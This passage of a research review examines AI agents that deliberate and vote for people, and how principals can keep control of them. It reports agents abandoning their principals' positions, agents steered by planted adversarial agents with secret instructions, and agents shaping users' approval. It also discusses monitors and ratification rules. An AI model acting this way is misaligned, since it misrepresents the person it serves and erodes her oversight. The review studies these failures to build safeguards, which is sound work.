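| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

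Five of the six models started far from the panel, and all six ended with a majority for halting construction. The agents did react to what they read. The summaries moved Qwen's agents by 28 points, but in the opposite direction from the panel. When the researchers asked the models directly, all six correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming, so not knowing the outcome doesn't explain the mismatch.

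The panel's figures look flat partly because they leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Many of the Korean panelists made up their minds during the process, and they split in roughly the same proportion as those who already had a view. A good simulation would have to reproduce this shift as well as the final percentage.

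The simulated debates were also much less detailed than the real event. The panel met for three days, with expert presentations, moderators and time for questions. The agents got two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, and each persona contained only five facts about the person. An agent that had interviewed Maria would know more about her, though the studies of interviews and survey records suggest this might not help much.

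Telling agents which side their respondents had taken at the start brought the final figures closer to the panel's. But when that side differed from the one an agent had chosen after reading the summaries, the agent ended on the respondent's starting side in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The improvement therefore came mostly from agents copying the starting side they were given.

### The same argument from different speakers

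Jang and colleagues also gave each reactor agent an argument against its current position and changed only the label identifying who had made it. With GPT-6-sol, 74.5% of agents switched sides when the argument had no label, 33.5% when it was attributed to an expert, 18.1% when it was attributed to another participant, and 92.6% when it was attributed to the agent itself in its last turn. Across the six models, 81% to 93% of agents switched when the argument was labeled as their own.

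The argument was the same each time, so its content can't explain these differences. People also consider the source of an argument, often with good reason, but it is odd that in every model an expert's name made the argument less convincing than no name at all. A label may alert the model that somebody is trying to persuade it. In the games where one agent asked another for money, agents were also less likely to give when they had noted an attempt at persuasion.

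An agent that sees a record of itself arguing for the other side may report the position that fits the record without being persuaded, which could explain the result for the agent's own words. If Maria's agent kept a faulty summary of the debate that showed it already supporting the toll, the summary could change its vote even if the evidence on rebates was worthless.

The researchers had switched off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a question before it answers. With reasoning on, an agent might notice that it had no good reason to change sides. Evidence from other experiments is mixed, and researchers should repeat both the solitary version and the test with labels, using models that reason.

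### Groups of agents that start out alike

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines 1,980 runs, each with a group of five agents. The runs covered 11 configurations of leading models, some with reasoning on, and 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In a third of the runs, the agents answered a survey twice with no discussion in between. In the rest, they talked for two rounds.

To measure whether a group reasons well about questions with no correct answer, Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Each participant rates a set of considerations, such as "low-paid commuters should not bear the cost", and ranks a few policies. For each pair of participants, the index uses one correlation to measure how alike their ratings of the considerations are, and another for their rankings of the policies. People whose reasons are similar should also rank the policies similarly,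 so the index penalizes the gap between the two correlations:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

Suppose Maria's and Tom's views correlate at 0.6 on considerations but only 0.2 on policies, a gap of 0.4, and the other two pairs in their group of three each have a gap of 0.1. The average gap is 0.2, which gives an index of 0.6. A perfectly consistent group scores 1. Discussion can raise the index by making people's policy preferences fit their reasons better, even if they still disagree about the toll.

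Human assemblies on these topics gained 0.099 on average. Groups of agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.029, with a margin of error that included zero. They did best on practical questions, especially one about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, where they gained about 0.24. Their scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and a Swedish city's policy on begging. The agents' discussions still scored almost as well as human ones for tone and structure, at 2.94 out of 4 against 2.98.

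The agents also disagreed much less than humans before discussion. The average distance between two agents' survey answers was about 6.5, roughly a third of the 18.8 between humans. Human groups moved closer together by 1.21 during discussion, while groups of agents moved slightly further apart, by 0.26 to 0.37. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5. Anthis and colleagues had a similar problem when simulated agents drafted rules for large groups of AI agents working together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, so the researchers switched the task to dividing budgets to create some conflict.

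These results are compatible with the Korean ones, in which even splits became large majorities, because the two studies set up their agents differently. Flechtner's agents represented nobody in particular and started out close to one another. Jang and colleagues put three personas from each of two opposing sides in every room, so their agents had much further to converge.

Flechtner also gave agents personas built from clusters of real assembly members' survey answers. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. People had come to agree more about policies than about considerations, whereas the agents came to agree more about considerations and their agreement on policies barely changed. This was a small pilot, with 60 discussions on three topics, but the pattern would be awkward for a representative. After a debate, Maria's agent could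 explain her opposition to the toll differently and still vote the same way.

### Stubborn jurors and compliant advisers

Other experiments have found agents that almost never change their minds, and agents that give in to anyone. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), language models play the jurors of the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one man gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a defendant. Of 18 simulated juries, 17 failed to reach a verdict. GPT-4o's juries averaged about one changed vote each. Juries using Llama 4 Scout, an open model, averaged two changed votes, or six when the jurors were told to keep an open mind.

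In 12 of the runs, Ersoz wrote each juror's starting vote into its persona, much like the line of text that stopped the drift in the Korean rooms. The personas also listed the juror's biases and the arguments it was supposed to make. When Ersoz removed the votes, one Llama jury acquitted, but GPT-4o changed position as rarely as before. Verdicts had to be unanimous, so one juror could prevent a verdict even if others had changed their minds. Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, but that is only a guess, because the two models differ in many other ways and each combination of model and instructions had only three runs.

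Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, found the reverse on questions with a correct answer. One agent read the opinions of five others and made the final decision. Some of the five had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models could resist one or two of these agents, but accuracy collapsed when there were three. When all five argued for the wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Longer arguments for the wrong answer also lowered accuracy more, and a model that reasons before answering was similarly vulnerable.

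Here the agent had no earlier position on record and had instructions to consider the others' opinions. A person with no reason to distrust five advisers might also follow three who agreed. The jurors had a role to play and a side to defend. Jang and colleagues' agents discounted a single argument from another participant, whereas the agents in this experiment faced up to five opponents at once. An agent can look principled or gullible because of how it was designed, even if no one has tested how it responds to a good argument.

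In the next experiment, agents changed position without hearing any arguments. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which pairs look for food along a line of nine locations. Locations further out offer more food but a greater risk of attack by a predator. Each partner picks a location, and the pair goes to the midpoint.

Pairs of agents moved towards each other, as pairs of people do, but the more cautious agent gave up more, whereas among people the bolder partner did. Agents told to avoid risk averaged location 3.1 when playing alone, and risk-seeking agents averaged 7.2. Pairs with one of each averaged 5.9, above the midpoint of about 5.1. People also responded about five times as strongly as agents to how far apart they were, and they tended to match a partner's concessions, which agents showed no detectable sign of doing.

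The game rewards boldness up to a point, so the cautious agents may just have been responding to that incentive. The experiment also used only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Still, a cautious principal should worry about an agent that gives up more than the other side without getting anything in return. Someone who looked only at the final compromise would think the agents behaved like people.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest changes. Two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas and of requests that might be unsafe to grant, each trying to persuade the other. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had switched its stated belief in 54.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. The models had no personas, so they had no principal to misrepresent and no text reminding them whose side they were on.

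Inconsistency probably explains little of GPT-5's figure, since it changed only 1.7% of its answers on political questions after doing its own research on related topics. But the quality of the arguments may not explain it either. In a second version, one model tried to persuade another using one of five techniques, such as presenting evidence, appealing to values or appealing to empathy. GPT-5 switched more often in response to evidence (72.7%) than to values (60.8%). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, switched between 22.8% and 24.4% of the time with every technique. Because the rates are so similar, this model may be responding more to being in a long argument than to what the argument contains.

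### Telling persuasion from drift

An experiment has to rule out other causes before anyone can conclude that the evidence on rebates changed an agent's vote. Most of the comparisons this requires are easy to run, because a developer can repeat the same debate hundreds of times with one thing changed.

| What else could explain the change | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the person | Its starting position and the person's own answer |
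| The model answers inconsistently | Asking again without a debate |
| The agent talked itself into it | Writing the same number of speeches alone |
| Every debate drifts to the same answer | Debates that start from opposite sides |
| The prompt fixes the agent's position | Debates with and without a reminder of its position |
| The agent follows the speaker or the crowd | The same argument under different names, from more or fewer speakers |
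| Any speech of that length would do | A strong argument and a weak one that are otherwise alike |

The last comparison is the most direct test of persuasion, but most of these experiments lack it. Suppose a speaker tells Maria's agent that the rebates will repay low-paid commuters in full, and the agent switches to supporting the toll in 45 of 100 runs. It switches in 40 of 100 when the same speech says the rebates will repay a tenth of the cost, and in 38 of 100 when it writes alone. Reporting that the evidence persuaded the agent 45% of the time would be misleading, because the larger rebate added only five switches per 100 runs.

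In simulations by Anthis and colleagues, agents who spoke later had more influence on the final budget. The researchers assigned the speaking order at random, so better arguments alone don't explain this. An experiment on the toll should therefore present the evidence about rebates early in some debates and late in others.

Experiments on people need some of the same controls. In the main study by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The study had no condition that asked people twice without a discussion in between, so some of that change may be ordinary inconsistency.

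An agent could pass every test in the table except the first and still be a poor representative. It might respond to strong arguments and ignore weak ones, but change its mind on issues where Maria would not change hers. To check for this, researchers would have to give real people and their agents the same arguments and compare each person with their own agent. The Shin-Kori poll could have allowed this comparison, but its organizers released individual answers only from the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could compare the agents only with the panel's totals.

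## How can a person keep control of an agent that revises positions?

Maria can't be sure beforehand that her agent will revise a position only when she would, but she can limit the damage from a bad revision. Some controls stop the agent from making it, some stop it from taking effect, and others only help her find out about it.

### Limits on what the agent may revise

The simplest control is to lock some of the four levels. A sensible default would let the agent revise means and beliefs about facts, but lock weights and values, unless Maria has instructed it otherwise.

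A prompt instruction is a weak way to enforce this, because the same model both follows the instruction and checks its own compliance. It would be safer to keep Maria's weights in a file only she can edit and have an ordinary program calculate the vote. The model would estimate the probability that the toll hurts low earners, and the program would combine that estimate with her weight of 0.7 on fairness.

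An agent that had come to favour the toll for some other reason could still justify voting for it by understating the probability of harm. With the scores used earlier, any figure below about 0.62 produces a vote for the toll. But Maria can check the agent's forecasts later, and if harms it rates at 30% keep happening 60% of the time, she will know not to rely on it. The file also has to define harm, for example as losing more than $5 a week after rebates, or the agent could change the definition instead of the forecast.

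The limits can also depend on how hard a mistake would be to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, calls for tighter controls on irreversible acts, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. The council could repeal a toll next year, so Maria might let her agent act on a new forecast. If the council were selling the bridge, she might require her approval for any revision.

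### When should the agent ask?

Ratification means the principal approves a decision before it takes effect. It guarantees that no vote departs from Maria's stated position without her agreement, provided that silence doesn't count as agreement. If she hasn't replied by the deadline, the agent should vote as she originally told it to.

The weakness of ratification is that it uses up her attention. Someone who gets forty requests a week will probably approve most of them unread, and the record will show her consenting to things she never considered. The agent therefore needs a rule for when to ask:

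ask if (chance she would reject the revision) × (loss if she would) > (cost of asking)

The left side is the expected loss from going ahead without her. Suppose answering a message takes Maria 2 minutes, and she would give up 50 minutes to prevent a vote she disagreed with. If there is a 0.2 chance that she would reject the revision, the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes, which is more than 2, so the agent should ask. With the same 2 and 50 minutes, it should ask whenever the chance is above 0.04.

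This rule assumes that the agent will otherwise make the revision. It could also drop the revision, which is a mistake only if Maria would have accepted it. Suppose her loss from that mistake would be 15.

| Chance she would reject | Cost of revising without asking | Cost of keeping her position | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 14.7 | 2 | Revise |
| 0.2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | Ask |
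| 0.9 | 45 | 1.5 | 2 | Keep her position |

In the last row, the simple rule would have the agent interrupt Maria with an idea she will almost certainly reject. The agent does better to leave her position unchanged.

Maria can roughly set the losses and how much an interruption matters by telling the agent which subjects are most important to her and how often it may interrupt. But the agent has to estimate the chance that she would reject a revision, and its estimate is likely to be too low. An agent that has just found a speech convincing may assume that Maria would too. If it puts the chance at 0.03 when it is really 0.2, it calculates an expected loss of 1.5 and doesn't ask her. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Maria's past answers are a better guide. If she rejected 3 of the last 20 similar revisions, the agent could start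 from 0.15.

The company that supplies the agent may also want to influence these numbers. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when an agent may serve their aims alongside its user's. A company that advertises an effortless agent has a reason to set the cost of asking too high. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, describes users as trading decision quality for less effort. Maria can make that trade for herself only if she can see and change the settings.

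### Thousands of small votes

Suppose Maria's agent revises her position on 1,000 minor votes a year. Each revision has a 0.2 chance of being one she would object to, and each of those is as bad for her as losing five minutes. The expected loss per vote is one minute, which is less than the two minutes it would take to ask her, so the agent never asks. Over the year, she loses the equivalent of nearly 17 hours, though asking her every time would take twice as long.

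The agent can do better by asking about recurring reasons. If 200 of the votes depend on whether a rebate makes a charge acceptable, and Maria rejects that principle, all 200 votes are wrong. The expected loss is 0.2 × 200 × 5 = 200, which easily justifies a ten-minute conversation.

Maria could also inspect a random sample of the other votes. If she would object to 20% of the revisions, a sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If she would object to only 5%, the sample misses them all 36% of the time. Sampling can therefore expose an agent that is often wrong, but it is likely to miss a rare, serious mistake.

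Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, discusses political scientists' distinction between "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a patrol, legislators monitor officials continually, whereas with a fire alarm they wait for citizens and interest groups to report wrongdoing. Fire alarms take less work, but they work only if somebody else can see the problem. A commuters' group could warn Maria that her agent had voted for the toll, but only if the vote were public, and she may want it secret. A second agent could monitor the first privately, preferably using another company's model so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

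### Sanctions and reasons

Accountability can work by sanction or by explanation. Mansbridge thinks democracies rely too much on sanctions, which assume that the representative's interests conflict with the principal's. A vote to keep or remove someone conveys little about what they did wrong, and tight control can spoil good work. In an experiment she cites, people who had been paid to solve puzzles did fewer once the pay stopped than people who had never been paid.

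This second drawback has no obvious equivalent in software. Maria can supervise an agent more closely than she could decently supervise an employee, without any known risk of discouraging it. But she can't expect threats to have much effect on it.

People can sanction the company behind the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes seven ways to constrain international bodies that voters can't remove, including lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. These could also work on AI companies, but mostly for faults that affect many people. A company is unlikely to change its model over one bad vote on a toll.

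In the "selection model" that Mansbridge (2008) describes in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, the principal chooses a like-minded representative and monitors it less. The principal needs good information about the representative's motives, or about past behaviour that reveals them. Mansbridge considers this model efficient when representatives are hard to monitor, face unpredictable decisions and must act flexibly. An agent in a council debate fits that description. She calls such representatives "gyroscopic" because they keep to their own direction, and she distinguishes them from Burke's trustees. Voters choose a gyroscopic representative because they expect it to go their way, without granting that it knows better than they do.

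In one respect, Maria can choose an agent more carefully than any voter can choose a politician. Before giving it any power, she can test it on fifty old bills she has already made up her mind about. But while a politician's convictions rarely change overnight, a company can replace the model behind her agent in an update. She would have to repeat the test each time that happened.

A representative chosen this way still has to explain its actions, and software can do that. Each time Maria's agent revises a position, it should report its old and new positions, which level changed, the evidence for the change and the best objection to it. The report gives her something specific to dispute, but if she gets it only after the vote, she can't stop the agent from voting on the new position.

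The reason an agent gives for changing its position may also be false, since language models often change position in debates for reasons other than the arguments. If the agent says the evidence about rebates changed its position, a developer can check by rerunning the debate without that evidence, which can't be done with a politician.

Mansbridge would disclose the facts and reasons behind a decision but not every word that led to it, because negotiators need some privacy to show that they understand the other side. That is a good rule for what outsiders may see of an agent's negotiations, but Maria should be able to read them in full.

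### Reversing a vote and dismissing the agent

Mansbridge thinks voters should be able to keep or remove a gyroscopic representative easily. Maria can dismiss her agent in seconds, but its past votes will stand unless the council lets her reverse them.

The council could treat agents' votes as provisional for two days. This would protect principals who read their reports promptly, but it would cause some problems for everyone else. If the toll passed by 510 votes to 490, eleven reversals would defeat it, and campaigners would spend the two days looking for eleven people willing to switch. The council also couldn't safely sign a contract for the toll gates until the period ended. Reversing an agent's decision is even harder in a market, where the other party may already have shipped the goods.

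In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier relies more on people's ability to dismiss an agent. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects people to abandon disloyal agents quickly as the cost of switching approaches zero. He would also give users complete control over the profile an agent builds of them. If they could take it with them, they wouldn't have to train a new agent from scratch.

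This assumes that people can tell when an agent serves them badly. In Project Deal, the employees whom Anthropic gave a weaker model didn't rate their deals as less fair. Switching agents also doesn't help much if rival models share the same default positions, and the models that Fulay and colleagues tested mostly did.

### Fixed positions and a changing statement

An assembly can also let its joint proposal change while every agent's position stays fixed. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, the October 2026 thesis, tested this with agents built from the records of 138 members of the Swiss parliament.

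For each legislative project, an agent wrote a position that matched the member's own recorded vote. Another language model acted as mediator and drafted four short statements on behalf of the member's party. Each agent noted what each draft got right, omitted or distorted, and gave a verdict, which the system converted to a rating from 1 to 5. The mediator then used the best-rated draft and the comments on it to write four more, and did this for five rounds.

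The thesis grouped each party's members into factions by their voting records, and counted a faction as covered if its average rating was at least 3.75. By the last round, the mediator's drafts covered more factions than the party's own press release on 10 of 12 projects for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for The Centre, but on only 3 of 7 for the Evangelical People's Party. This comparison makes the mediator look somewhat better than it is, because parties also write press releases to look united. Coverage fell for all three parties tested when the agents drafted statements themselves, without the mediator.

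With this design, no speech could persuade Maria's agent to support the toll, but the mediator could still add a rebate to the proposal to meet her concern. The drawback is that her agent can't learn, so even if the evidence shows that rebates work, it will keep marking down drafts because of an outdated forecast. A developer could fix that by letting the agent revise only its beliefs about facts.

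The thesis acknowledges that a statement that includes something for every faction can also hide what the factions disagree about. Voters may need to know about that disagreement more than they need a text everyone can accept.

An agent with a fixed position can still misjudge whether a text satisfies the person it stands for. The thesis compared agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on what the same members had said in speeches about the same projects. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. This is a good reason for the thesis's rule that agents never cast votes themselves.

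### Does the agent still represent her?

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* proposes a test based on outcomes. Requiring an agent to copy a person's every word would be too strict, because two speeches can differ in style and lead to the same decision. Checking one remark at a time would be too lenient, since small differences can build up over a discussion. Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare the results of the whole process. In simplified form, their measure is

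gap = the largest value of | expected payoff with the person − expected payoff with the agent |

The payoff is how good the group's decision is for the person, and "largest" means the largest across all the decision procedures and payoffs under consideration. A smaller gap means a better representative.

The person in this comparison takes part in the discussion, so she hears the arguments. An agent could fail the test by sticking to Maria's stated position when the debate would have changed her mind, or by giving it up when she would have kept it.

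Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on a dataset from Britain, in which groups of three to five people wrote opinions on a political question. A mediator model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write each person's critique and tested them on 330 sessions with new people and new questions. Predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all when the trained models' critiques replaced those of one participant or the whole group, but it fell significantly when the critiques came from untrained models.

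Jarrett and colleagues also had a large model compare the resulting statements with those based on the real critiques. Scores fell 30 points below the maximum when the smallest untrained model replaced everyone, but only 13 points when it replaced one person. They suspect that the mediator ignores unusual critiques. A representative can therefore look accurate only because it has no influence. In a council with a thousand voters, Maria's agent could vote against her wishes every time without changing any result.

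The formula can avoid this problem because it takes the largest gap over a range of procedures, and researchers can include one in which Maria's agent decides alone. If the agent would then impose a toll that she would refuse after hearing the debate, the gap is large, even if her vote matters little in the real council.

The experiment's payoffs came from a model that predicts how much people would agree with a statement. Jarrett and colleagues concede that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling something a representative. They also intend their agents for simulations, not as substitutes for people who are accountable for decisions.

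### Approval that the agent has produced

The agent that revises Maria's position usually also explains the revision to her, so her later approval may be weaker evidence that the revision was right than it seems. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lang describes an "interference problem", in which an AI adviser that is supposed to work from a person's values ends up shaping them. People often give machines more authority than they deserve. If her agent tells Maria that she is really a pragmatist about tolls, she may believe it and start to act like one. Her approval would be sincere, but it would be little evidence that the agent had represented her when it voted.

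Researchers could test for this by taking several hundred people whose agents had made the same revision and randomly assigning each to read either a strong case for the revision or an equally strong case against it. To match the cases, they could first try them on people without agents and choose two that moved opinion equally far in opposite directions.

If 80% of people who read the case for a revision approve it, and 74% of those who read the case against it also approve, the presentation made little difference. If the figures are instead 85% and 30%, and neither case turns anyone against the side it argues for, then 30% of people would approve either way, 15% would reject the revision either way, and 55% would side with whichever case they read. An agent that showed people only the case for its revision could then report 85% approval, even though most of them might have rejected it after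 reading the other case.

A large difference shows that people's approval depends on which side they hear, so agents should ask them before making that kind of revision and present both sides when asking. The difference doesn't prove manipulation, because good evidence ought to persuade people.

This experiment compares two halves of a group, and Maria can't be in both. Her agent could run a weaker version over the year by tossing a coin before each request to decide which case she reads first. If she approves nine of ten revisions when the favourable case comes first and four of ten when it comes second, her approval depends too much on the order.

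### Reasoning together

Maria will change too, and her agent has to decide how to respond. Lang calls this the "anchoring problem" for personalised advisers. An adviser can "drop anchor" and preserve the values a person started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she now professes. In one of his examples, an aspiring vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser reminds her of her ideal, and she replies that she doesn't hold it. The adviser may have misread her, she may have changed, or she may be making excuses. "I never believed that" suggests a misreading and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but someone making excuses could say either.

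Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the person must give each other reasons. The adviser asks what the person used to believe, how they felt about its suggestion and what has changed. A sudden, important and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser keeps its existing account of the person's values until it learns more. It can't veto the person's choices, but it can decline to revise that account.

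An adviser that declines to update its account of Maria is fairly harmless, because she can ignore its advice. But an agent that votes for her would be voting on values she had disowned. She shouldn't have to convince it that she has changed her mind before it does what she says. Unless she has arranged otherwise, a representative should follow her latest instruction and ask any questions afterwards.

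Lang's standard of proof works better when it applies to the agent's own proposals. A new forecast based on a published survey may need only a line in the report. But if the agent thinks Maria should care less about fairness, it should have to make that case to her and change the weight only if she agrees. It should make the case in the restrained style Lang suggests as a default, in plain text with as little slant as possible.

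Krier's "personal advocate" would learn about its principal through long conversations and adjustable settings, then negotiate with other people's agents for her. He writes that "an agent's alignment should follow the principal's own evolution", so Maria would change first and the agent would follow. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for a British research agency, also imagines agents that continuously align to people's preferences. Gwern, in *Guardian Angels*, proposes personal models that emulate a user's values to amplify the user rather than replace them.

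Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct its principal's biases. For example, people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If Maria's agent bargained as if she didn't have this bias, it would be acting on a position she hasn't taken, so it should ask her first.

A person's views may not change in a single direction either. Schrage (2026) argues in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* that the usual theory wrongly treats the principal as one self, when the hard question is which of her selves the agent serves. Maria may favor the toll when she is stuck in traffic on Monday morning, then oppose it again on Sunday after lunch with a cousin who cleans offices at night. If her agent follows every change of mind, her vote depends on which day the council meets. She could tell it to obey her instructions on particular votes at once, but to change her weights only if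 she confirms the change a week later.

Making the agent follow Maria's views does not protect her if the agent has changed those views. If she talks to it every day and gradually adopts its model's default positions, it will seem to follow her perfectly. She should therefore keep a dated copy of the answers she gave before she first used the agent. Once a year, she could answer the same questions again without its help, compare the two sets, and try to explain each difference in her own words.
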